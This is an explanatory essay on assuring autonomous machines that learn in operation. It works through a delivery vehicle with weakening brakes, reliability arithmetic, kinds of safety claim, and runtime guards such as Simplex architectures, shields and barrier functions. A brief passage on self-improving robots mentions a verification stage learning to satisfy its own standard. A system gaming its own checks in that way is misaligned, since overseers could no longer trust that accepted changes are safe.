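# Assuring autonomous systems that learn in operation to handle unforeseen events

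## Why learning during operation is hard to assure

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a vehicle, aircraft or robot, that acts without direct control by a human operator. Many of these machines contain learning components, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Examples include a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images and an adaptive controller that retunes its steering commands as the tyres wear. Most learning components stop changing before the machine goes into service, but some keep changing while it runs. Engineers want this ability because it might save a machine from a failure that nobody planned for, but safety assessors are wary of it because their methods depend on examining a machine before it is used.

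Suppose a small driverless delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) when its brakes lose part of their force and no fault light comes on. The next time the vehicle has to stop, it slows less than its software predicts, and the gap it has been leaving to the traffic ahead is now too short. If the software compared the slowing it commanded with the slowing the vehicle achieved, it could estimate after some braking how much force remains, and start braking earlier from then on. This would be useful, but before the vehicle leaves the depot, somebody has to argue that the self-correction will make matters better and not worse, for a fault whose size and timing nobody knows.

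### The plant, the controller and the safe set

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, which here is the vehicle with its motor, brakes, tyres and load. The controller is the software that sends commands to the actuators, the devices such as brake cylinders that act on the plant. Sensors measure how the plant responds, the controller corrects its commands, and the loop repeats many times a second.

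Engineers design a controller using a model of the plant, a set of equations that predict how the plant will respond to each command. If the model is inaccurate or the plant changes, an adaptive controller tries to compensate by adjusting its internal parameters, as Rushby explains in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*.

The safe set is the collection of states from which the system can still avoid harm using the controls it has. For the delivery vehicle, a state is roughly its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. The vehicle is inside the safe set when it is far behind a parked lorry, but at the same speed just short of the bumper it is outside, though it has not hit anything yet. The set depends on the plant, so it shrinks as soon as the brakes weaken, and a vehicle that was inside may then be outside without having done anything different.

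*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that a failed actuator can make a state uncontrollable, meaning that no command will influence it. A failed sensor can make a state unobservable, so that no controller can work out what the plant is doing. Both limits apply to adaptive controllers as much as to fixed ones, so learning cannot overcome them.

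### Learning before use and learning in use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines two kinds of learning in its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Offline learning ends with development, when the developers freeze the model. In online learning, the model's parameters keep changing during operation as the system gathers new data.

The FAA avoids the term "on-line", partly because it might suggest a connection to the Internet. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, calls a component "learned AI" if it is static in operation and "learning AI" if it keeps changing. The FAA separates the two because they need different kinds of assurance. A manufacturer may collect service data, retrain a learned component and issue an update, but each new version goes through safety assurance before anyone flies with it.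 With learning AI it is "not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to address the learning itself. For example, a braking controller that adjusted itself ten times a second would go through 36,000 versions in an hour, too many to test one by one, and most would exist on only one vehicle for a tenth of a second.

Some controllers change their behaviour without learning. Aircraft software commonly looks up controller settings in a table indexed by flight conditions such as speed. Wilkinson and colleagues class this as non-adaptive, since engineers worked out every row beforehand. An adaptive controller refines its settings from measurements of its own performance. For the delivery vehicle, a table with rows for dry, wet and icy roads would deal with weak brakes only if engineers had written a row for them.

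### What an assurance case promises

Assurance is justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable, and the work that produces that confidence. This work usually results in an assurance case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI agents, stresses that an assurance case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim and which assumptions limit it, so a collection of tests is not enough.

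For example, in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a wing-mounted camera and a neural network with more than two million adjustable parameters. One claim was that the aircraft does not veer off the runway. A narrower claim was that it stays within two metres of the centreline, and they estimated the probability of this from simulated taxi runs at different times of day and in different weather. The developers had trained the network offline, so the simulator and the aircraft could use the same network.

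An assurance case depends on its evidence and its context. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, cites the requirement in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, that valid evidence support every claim. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, add that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning and the faults the analysts considered. For example, a brake test on a dry road with new pads is valid evidence only for those conditions.

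### Four steps to the difficulty

Engineers choose the settings of a non-adaptive controller from what they know of the plant beforehand, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that both performance and robustness may degrade if the real plant or environment turns out to be different. Designers can get some protection by adding margin, such as having the delivery vehicle keep a following distance that would suffice with half its braking force. The vehicle would then travel more slowly every day to guard against a fault it may never have, and the distance would still be too short if the brakes lost more than half their force. Learning seems attractive because the controller would adjust only when the plant has changed. But Wilkinson and colleagues see no benefit in adaptation where engineers know the plant well across its whole range of use, and an adaptive controller that refines its settings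 slowly can be less robust than a fixed one.

When a system learns in operation, it changes the component that the assurance evidence describes. Safety requirements are based on the assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Engineers can predict a conventional controller's performance reasonably well from its configuration and conditions, but according to Wilkinson and colleagues, they also need the learning history to predict an adaptive controller's performance. For example, two identical delivery vehicles that learn on different routes over a winter may brake differently by spring. Asaadi and colleagues conclude that on-line learning can invalidate an assurance case that a regulator or customer has already accepted.

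The change may also make the system worse. The FAA warns of systems that learn anomalous or inaccurate information and so weaken their original safety profile. The system may adjust to noise in the sensor readings instead of the plant's actual behaviour. After a few stops on an uphill street, a crude learner could overestimate the brakes' strength and then brake later on the way down. Rushby observes that the learning mechanism shares the control task with the controller, so an argument about the controller alone no longer covers what the vehicle does. Some evidence, such as a strength test on the brake mounting, remains valid whatever the software learns, but the evidence about behaviour lapses, and most safety claims for an autonomous vehicle are about behaviour.

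The usual remedy for a changed component is to test it again and revise the argument, but an emergency leaves no time to gather new evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* lists three things that traditional assurance cases assume: a stable artifact, a stable body of evidence and a process of change that people manage. An emergency removes all three. Asaadi and colleagues recommend revising the written argument between missions, at well-defined points, because its main purpose is to convince people. The delivery vehicle covers ten metres every second, so it cannot wait for that revision during an emergency.

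Researchers have tried to close this gap with arguments that update automatically using data from monitors on the running system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) surveys several such schemes and finds that they generally connect poorly with the verification done at design time. Also, a monitor may show that confidence has fallen and that the vehicle should act cautiously, but this is not evidence that the newly learned behaviour is safe.

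The learner also needs time to adjust after an event, and during this adaptation transient it may behave worse than before. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many adaptive controllers have a trade-off between speed and stability. A controller tuned to adapt quickly can overreact and become unstable, while one tuned for stability takes longer to reach the right settings. The delivery vehicle also gets data about weak brakes only when it brakes, so its first informative measurement may come during a stop for which it already needs to have adapted.

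The mechanism meant to check the new behaviour can also fail. Engineers can let the learner change freely and place a guard, a monitor that does not learn, between it and the plant. The guard corrects, limits or replaces the learner's commands, and it may hand over to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. This approach is called runtime assurance, or a Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues build their research agenda around it in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They argue that good benchmark results for a single model do not establish that the whole system fails safely in unforeseen conditions.

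A guard, though, moves the burden of proof to the monitor and the backup. The FAA's research plans ask whether the designers got the monitor's model right, how confident anyone can be that the backup guarantees safety, and why, if it does, it is not the primary system. The usual answer to the last question is that the backup is safe but slow or clumsy. That is reasonable in normal conditions, but if the brakes weaken, a backup that engineers verified with full braking force also loses the basis of its guarantee. For controllers that reconfigure themselves after large changes, Wilkinson and colleagues say it may be infeasible to set limits on the learned parameters or to provide any fallback, in which case the safety argument rests wholly on analysis done before deployment.

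Guards also run on computers and read sensors. If a faulty speed sensor feeds both the learner and the guard, the guard will approve the learner's mistake. Topcu and colleagues describe autonomous systems as inheriting the vulnerabilities of their building blocks, including software from supply chains that the developer does not control. A guard built from the same blocks inherits the same vulnerabilities.

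### Three kinds of surprise

An unforeseen event is a fault, damage or condition that the designers did not include in their requirements, models or tests. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad et al., 2020) explains why such events will keep occurring. People invent new objects after a system has shipped. Developers short of time or money leave out unlikely events. Customers use the system in places that its developers never considered, and attackers look for what the developers missed. Conditions also combine in exponentially many ways, so they cannot all be tested.

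Guarantees about a system that learns in operation are stronger when more of the designers' model still holds after the unforeseen event. They are strongest for a known kind of fault of unknown size, weaker for a new combination of known faults, and weakest for a kind of event that nobody modelled.

The delivery vehicle's partly failed brake is a known kind of fault, but its size is unknown. The designers' equations include a number for braking force, but the designers did not foresee what value it would take or when it would change. An engineer may still be able to prove that the vehicle stops in time for every remaining force above a stated fraction of full braking force, without knowing which value will occur. The guarantee no longer holds below that fraction.

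Now suppose that the speed sensor also reads low. The engineers may have found that braking earlier compensates for weak brakes if the speed reading is right, and that braking hard compensates for the faulty sensor if the brakes are sound. Although both results are correct, neither applies when the two faults occur together. Analysts can study combinations, but twenty single faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and varying the severity of each fault adds more cases. In practice, a guarantee covers the combinations that analysts listed, or those whose joint effect stays within a bound they set in advance.

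A kind of event that nobody modelled is worse because the equations cannot represent it. For example, the failing brakes might grip on one side only, so that the vehicle swerves as it slows, while the designers' model describes only motion along a straight line. The learner can adjust only the model's existing parameters, so it may settle on a braking force that fits the measurements tolerably but does not predict the swerve.

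EASA's distinction between outliers and novelties helps show why this is hard even to notice. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions, with their ranges, under which a learning component should work. An outlier is data outside the range of at least one listed parameter. A novelty is data that appears to be inside the domain but would have counted as outside if the developers had described the domain properly with at least one more parameter. A monitor that compares readings with the listed ranges will catch a braking force below the permitted minimum, but it will miss the swerve if every listed quantity looks normal and sideways motion is not listed. The middle kind of surprise can go undetected in a similar way, since each fault may lie within its own range, although EASA does allow one parameter's range to depend on another's value.

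For events outside the model, designers must rely mostly on general precautions. Marron and colleagues propose building in rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", which for a delivery vehicle in a factory yard might mean stopping immediately. The rule is sensible, but it comes with no proof that slowing down is safe in a situation the designers could not describe. A vehicle with failing brakes can also slow down only as much as its remaining brakes or other means of slowing allow.

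## Choosing a safety claim that learning does not invalidate

The most direct safety claim for the delivery vehicle would be a failure rate, such as less than one dangerous failure per million hours of driving, and the most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without such a failure. This approach does not work for a component that learns in operation, but the arithmetic behind it helps identify what kind of claim could replace it.

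### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of p per hour. The probability of driving for T hours without one is then e^(−pT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the test must be long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass it without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pT) = 0.05 gives pT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so T ≈ 3/p. A claim of less than one failure per million hours therefore needs about 3 million failure-free hours, and a claim of less than one per billion needs about 3 billion, or roughly 342,000 years of continuous driving by a single vehicle.

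By the same rule, T hours without a failure support a claim of at most 3/T failures per hour. If a braking controller changes every 10 hours, no version collects more than 10 hours of evidence, so the strongest claim it can support is at most 0.3 failures per hour. A thousand vehicles running the same version for those 10 hours would lower that bound to 0.0003, but vehicles that learn separately do not run the same version. Adding up the hours of successive versions only bounds the average failure rate of the versions that have already run, and the next version may be far worse.

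*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through this problem for conventional software such as flight controls. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one fails would take 114 years. This calculation assumes that the probability of failure on each input stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that if it varied, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of the mission, which would take even more testing. A system that learns is harder still to test, because its failure rate also depends on its learning history.

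An assessor who extrapolates a learner's improvement may find that it would take too long to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this kind of extrapolation on data from an earlier debugging experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bug removals. Extending that trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The programmers in the experiment also looked for the cause of each failure, whereas a learner adjusts to whatever data arrive, so there is less reason to expect its failure rate to fall so steadily.

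Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same result using Bayesian methods, which treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours, so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. After 10 hours without failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is about 1%. A strong prior belief could raise this probability, but it would need its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an assessor to conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the assessor must essentially have believed that before testing began.

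They also noted that programmers can introduce a new fault when they repair an old one, and that "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A change learned in operation is like a repair that nobody has reviewed, and the system changes again before it has run long enough to give confidence in the previous change.

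Manufacturers of conventional systems can ease the problem by expanding deployment in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for a new type of aircraft. At certification, the assessor needs confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of flying, which then count as evidence for a larger fleet. Researchers have since developed a version for autonomous vehicles called "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). But experience from one stage supports the next only if the software stays the same or the assessor has a separate reason to trust the change.

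### When an old record counts for a new version

Some standards, such as IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accept past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, so a record from before any change does not count. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think an engineer could reasonably call this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system. The old record is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant.

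Their answer uses conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as being 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. The method then finds the least favourable result among all the probability distributions that fit those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cautions that such results are conservative only relative to the stated beliefs.

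*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for a system that acts on demand, such as an emergency brake. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the replacement, the worst-case expected failure probability is 11% per demand. A thousand tests without failure reduce it to about 0.1%, but further testing cannot lower it any more, because the assessor never claimed a lower failure rate for the old system.

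They also found that it is optimistic to start from the old system's record when assessing the new one, even if the new one is certain to be better. This is because an improved version of a terrible system may be only fairly bad, and a fairly bad system is more likely to pass a test than a terrible one. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 failure-free tests is 26 per million demands, whereas starting from the old system's distribution would give about 9 per million.

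More evidence about the old system can even reduce confidence in the new one. If the old system turns out to be nearly perfect, "no worse than the old one" becomes hard to meet, and the assessor has already allowed some chance that the new version may not meet it. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this problem by requiring a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement, that the new version is probably no worse however good the old one was. An engineer could justify this belief after adding an independent safety monitor, since the new system should then fail only in cases where the old one also failed. However, the paper's formula implies that no record of the old system, however long, can raise confidence in an untested new version above the confidence that the change was an improvement.

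Reusing earlier evidence can save only a modest amount of new testing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, modelled a vehicle that had driven safely in autumn and winter and was about to drive in spring and summer, when they expected fewer dangerous conditions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from autumn and winter replaced about 120 from spring and summer. The software was the same in both periods, and they leave software changes for future work.

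These methods suit a manufacturer that issues an occasional update, because engineers can analyse the change and then test the new version. When a system learns in operation, they have no time to do either. The safety claim therefore has to be about something that stays fixed while the system changes. The four candidates are a guard, the learning rule, the frequency of errors over time, and the procedure for accepting changes.

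### Claims about a guard

A guard claim is a claim that the vehicle stays in its safe set whatever commands the learner sends. Because it covers every possible command, it also covers every version of the learner, including future ones.

Measuring the guard's coverage (the fraction of dangerous situations it resolves) once is not enough to support this claim, because coverage can change when the learner does. An engineer could estimate the crash rate by multiplying the number of dangerous situations the learner causes per kilometre by the fraction the guard misses, but would have to measure both again after the learner changed. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) explains that as a learner improves, it may stop causing the situations that the guard handles well and go on causing those it handles badly. For example, if a learner causes 100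 dangerous situations per million kilometres and coverage is 99%, there is one crash. If training cuts the situations to 20 but coverage falls to 90%, there are two crashes, although the learner by itself has become five times safer.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used a laser scanner to detect obstacles. They saved the network at successive stages of training and ran each version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the crashes with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective and could make the whole car less safe even when the network alone drove more safely. The car was primitive and its training immature, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is. Because it can happen,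 a coverage figure measured for one version of the network should not be carried over to the next.

A guard claim therefore needs an argument that covers every command from every state in the safe set. Engineers must assume that the guard can always override the learner, that the learner cannot alter the guard, that the guard's sensors and computer work, and that the plant stays within stated limits, such as keeping at least half of its full braking force. These assumptions are easier to check if the guard is simple. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems, and mention a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing even that figure by testing takes about 30,000 demands without failure, and the tests must include the hardest cases because the learner influences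 which cases occur.

The guard claim still holds if braking force drops, down to the stated limit. Several faults together can make it false unless the engineers have also limited the faults' combined effect. An event outside the guard's model, such as brakes that grip on only one side, can make it false without warning.

### Claims about the learning rule

A learner's parameters change, but the rule that changes them can stay fixed. Engineers can therefore try to prove a property of the rule, for example that the error never exceeds a stated bound and shrinks to a small value within a stated time. One such proof, usually a proof of stability, covers every version of the controller that the rule produces, as long as the controlled system belongs to a stated class. For the delivery vehicle, the class might include any braking force between 30% and 100% of normal, provided that the force changes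 no more than once an hour and the sensor noise is small.

Engineers must assume that the plant belongs to the class, that the software implements the rule correctly, and that the data contain enough information to learn from. They also have to compare the proven bound with the room the vehicle has. If the predicted stopping distance can be wrong by 4 metres while the rule adjusts, the proof rules out a collision only if the vehicle keeps at least 4 metres to spare.

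The class can include a range of sizes for one fault, but combinations of faults are harder to cover. Suppose the brakes are at half force and the vehicle slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the speed sensor reads 20% low, both the speed and the deceleration appear 20% too small, and the predicted stopping distance is 16 metres. If the vehicle also measures distance with that sensor, it will record 16 metres, so the rule makes no correction. The proof holds only if the class also includes that sensor fault. An event that nobody modelled is outside the class, so the proof does not cover it.

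### Claims about how often errors occur

Some errors are tolerable if they are rare enough. An engineer may then be able to promise a long-run error rate without knowing anything about how the learner works.

Suppose the vehicle predicts its stopping distance before each stop and adds a margin. If it travels further than the predicted distance plus the margin, the stop counts as a miss and the vehicle increases the margin by 19 centimetres. After any other stop, it reduces the margin by 1 centimetre. One miss offsets 19 successes, so the margin can settle only if about one stop in 20 is a miss.

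The engineer can turn this into a firm limit on the number of misses. Assume that the margin starts at zero and that no miss occurs when it is 200 centimetres or more. The margin can then never exceed 219 centimetres. After N stops with m misses, it has changed by 19m − (N − m), which is 20m − N, so m can be at most (N + 219)/20. In 1,000 stops there can be no more than 60 misses. This limit holds whatever the learner does to its predictions, provided that 200 centimetres is always enough and that the vehicle recognises each miss.

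However, the limit does not control when the misses happen. They could all come in the minutes after the brakes weaken, and even one may cause a collision. One miss in 20 stops is also far more frequent than one failure in a million hours. Engineers can use a frequency claim for errors that do little harm, or for predictions that a guard will check before the vehicle acts on them.

If the brakes weaken by an unknown amount, the long-run frequency recovers as long as the largest margin is still enough, though the misses cluster just after the fault. If a speed sensor is also faulty, the claim can fail, because the vehicle may record a miss as a success. A new kind of event can leave the claim true but useless. For example, a vehicle that swerves as it brakes might stop within the predicted distance every time but end up in the wrong lane.

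### Claims about how changes are accepted

A manufacturer can also let the learner generate changes but apply each one only after it passes a fixed set of checks. The safety claim is then about the checks, for example that they let through fewer than one harmful change in 1,000.

The checks have to stay outside the learner's control. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes a verification stage that accepts or rejects each change. The robot may revise this stage too, but only if an independent evaluator judges the revision on tasks that the robot's improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Otherwise the verification stage could learn to satisfy its own standard without becoming better. The checks should also cover the whole vehicle with its guard, given what Terrosi and colleagues found.

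Small risks add up over many changes. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one in 100 is harmful, and a controller that changes every 10 hours makes 100 changes in about six weeks of continuous running. Even after 50 good changes, the next still has about a 2% chance of being harmful, by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods. For someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts, the formula gives the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To show directly that the checks miss fewer than one harmful change in 1,000, the manufacturer would have to try them on about 3,000 harmful changes without a miss.

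The claim holds only if the checks represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. It can still hold when the strength of the brakes is unknown, since the manufacturer can test each change at many strengths. It fails for combinations of conditions that the manufacturer left out of the checks and for events that nobody thought of. The checks also take time, and the vehicle keeps using the old version while they run, so accepted changes can help with slow wear but not with an emergency.

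### Which claim to make for which hazard

An engineer can choose a claim for each hazard of the delivery vehicle by asking these questions in order:

1. Can a single error cause serious harm? If it cannot, and the vehicle can measure its errors, a frequency claim may be enough.
2. If it can, is there a guard that would keep the vehicle safe and still leave it useful? If so, make the guard claim and let the learner work within the guard's limits.
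3. If there is no such guard, can the adjustment wait until the vehicle is back at the depot? If so, make the claim about the acceptance procedure.
4. If the adjustment cannot wait, can engineers define the class of plants and show that the worst error during learning fits within the available margin? If so, make the claim about the learning rule.
5. If none of these works, do not rely on learning. Restrict where, when or how fast the vehicle drives.

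| Hazard | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting something ahead because the brakes are weak | Guard, for braking force above a stated limit | One error can injure someone, and the vehicle can usually stop safely |
| Stops that jolt the cargo | Error frequency | Each jolt does little harm, and the vehicle can measure it |
| Slow changes in grip as the tyres wear | Acceptance procedure | The change takes weeks, so the depot can test each adjustment |
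| Tipping over when a tall load shifts | Learning rule, for all loads up to a stated weight and height | Hard braking could topple the vehicle, and the correction cannot wait |
| Swerving because the brakes grip on one side | None until engineers add sideways motion to the model | The event is outside the model on which every claim depends |

The engineer still has to choose the guard's limit for weak brakes. If full braking slows the vehicle at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, ignoring reaction time. At half force it needs 20 metres, so a guard that keeps a 20-metre gap covers any loss of braking force up to half. At 40% of full force the vehicle needs 25 metres, and with a 20-metre gap it would hit a parked lorry at about 4.5 metres per second.

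Learning could in principle cover faults that leave less than half the braking force, but the first hard stop may come before the vehicle has learned of the fault. Driving at 8.9 metres per second instead of 10 would let the vehicle stop within the same 20 metres with only 40% of its braking force. It could also make a firm test stop in an empty part of the yard before each trip and refuse to leave if the brakes are below half force. Neither measure involves learning, and both are easier to justify than a controller that changes on the road. The test stop does not cover a fault that develops during the trip, so the lower speed is still useful.

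If the engineer still wants the vehicle to learn about its brakes, the safest arrangement is to let the learner lengthen the gap but never shorten it below the guard's minimum. This resembles adding a safety monitor. However, Terrosi and colleagues note that autonomous cars in road tests have often been hit from behind after braking hard, so the engineer would have to check that the extra caution does not cause accidents.

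This vehicle's brakes should probably not learn in operation. Driving slightly slower avoids much of the risk, stopping is usually safe, and adjustments for slow changes can wait until the vehicle is at the depot. The case for learning is stronger when a machine cannot stop safely. An aircraft with a damaged wing has to keep flying, and if its fixed controller can no longer keep it flying, the only safety claim left may be one about the learning rule.

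## Building a guard that does not learn

The Simplex architecture began as a way to replace control software without stopping the plant. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the method and applies it to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. A learner's update to itself poses the same problem as an engineer's upgrade, because either would let an unverified controller command the plant. Engineers can leave that controller unverified if they verify the parts around it. ASTM (2021), a standards body, has since described a version of the method for aircraft.

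### The four parts

The architecture has an untrusted controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a backup controller. The untrusted controller does the normal work. On the delivery vehicle, it is the learner, which sends speed and braking commands several times a second. Engineers prove nothing about it, so it can be a neural network, an adaptive controller or even a person.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the controller being guarded was a student pilot. In May 2016 the pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the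 desert. It needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot.

The monitor measures the plant's state and determines whether the backup could still keep the plant safe. Detecting failures only after they happen is not enough, because a vehicle can leave its safe set before it hits anything.

Measuring the system's state can be the hard part of building a guard. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a guard for an aircraft that taxis using a neural network and a camera. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and acceleration measurements respectively. The guard uses the estimate with the highest confidence to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network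 time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. In one demonstration, the developers deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the guard intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer still asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. It is not obvious that they can for this aircraft, because one of the monitors also has to find a painted line in a camera image.

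The switching rule determines whether the learning controller or the backup controls the plant. An unlatched rule returns control to the learning controller as soon as the state is acceptable again, but it may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out actuators. A latched rule keeps the backup in control until a release condition holds, such as approval from a human operator. Auto GCAS uses a temporary latch, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

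The rule also has to avoid acting too early. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers of Auto GCAS decided that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

The backup controller takes the plant to a state that it can hold indefinitely. A road vehicle can stop, and an aircraft can circle. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a satellite that turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground. The paper calls a guard a recovery guardrail if it only prevents a particular violation, and a reversionary one if it switches to another controller that can also finish the mission.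 The delivery vehicle could have both kinds: an emergency stop and a simple program that drives it back to the depot at walking pace. The program would be more useful, but engineers would also have to verify its steering and its response to traffic.

### Allowing for one decision delay

The guard works only if, from every state the monitor permits, the backup can still bring the system to safety after one decision delay. The delay includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the computation and the time the actuators take to respond. Until the delay ends, the untrusted controller still controls the system and may send the worst command available to it.

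Let B be the set of states from which the backup keeps the plant safe from then on. Let R(x, τ) be the set of states the plant can reach from state x within time τ under any command. The monitor may permit x only if R(x, τ) lies entirely inside B.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared, and the delay is 0.2 seconds. It covers 2 metres during the delay and needs another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so the guard must act when the gap is 12 metres. This assumes the learner holds its speed during the delay. If it could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would reach 10.4 metres per second and need about 12.9 metres in all. The engineer can use the larger figure or, as the calculations below assume, block acceleration whenever an obstacle is near.

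*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) divides the condition into two problems and shows how to generate proofs for both automatically. The first is whether the guard makes decisions often enough. The second is whether the system returns to a lower level of risk within a stated time after the guard switches.

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general rule for Simplex guards with a proof-checking program. An engineer who wants to apply it has to choose a handover condition, which describes the states in which the backup can take over, and then prove three things:

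1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor permits the state or the handover condition holds.
2. From any safe state, however the untrusted controller behaves until the monitor's next check, the system remains safe, and if the monitor no longer permits the state, the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

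Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop short of a wall 20 metres away. It can accelerate and brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The handover condition requires the vehicle to have covered at most 10 metres and to be going no faster than 10 metres per second, so that it can stop in the remaining 10 metres. They did not know how often the monitor had to sample until they attempted the proof.

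This proof assumes only a limit on the untrusted controller's acceleration. Retraining the controller therefore does not invalidate the proof, provided that the motor cannot exceed that limit. Hobbs and colleagues caution, though, that a guard should increase confidence in a system and not replace all confidence in its main controller.

### Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters

A plain Simplex guard can only pass on the learner's command or the backup's. The delivery vehicle's guard therefore does nothing at 12.1 metres and brakes fully at 12, which is hard on the cargo. Other guards interfere less but require more computation or a harder proof.

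If the learner chooses from a short list of actions, such as accelerate, hold and brake, engineers can build a shield, which blocks the unsafe actions in each state. They divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and mark every cell that contains a collision. They then mark every cell where every action could lead to a marked cell, and repeat until no new cells qualify. The shield blocks any action that could lead from an unmarked cell to a marked one. It always leaves at least one action, because otherwise the engineers would have marked the cell.

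A shield is quick to use because the vehicle only looks up an entry in a table, but the table soon becomes large. Twenty bands of speed and 50 of distance make 1,000 cells, and adding ten bands each for load, slope and wetness makes a million. Coarser cells make the table easier to store, but if they are too coarse, the shield blocks much of the yard.

A control barrier function suits commands that vary continuously, such as braking force. Engineers define a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The guard accepts a command u only if

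dh/dt ≥ −γh(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, so the inequality allows it to fall quickly. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all and the plant cannot leave the set. If the learner's command breaks the inequality, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

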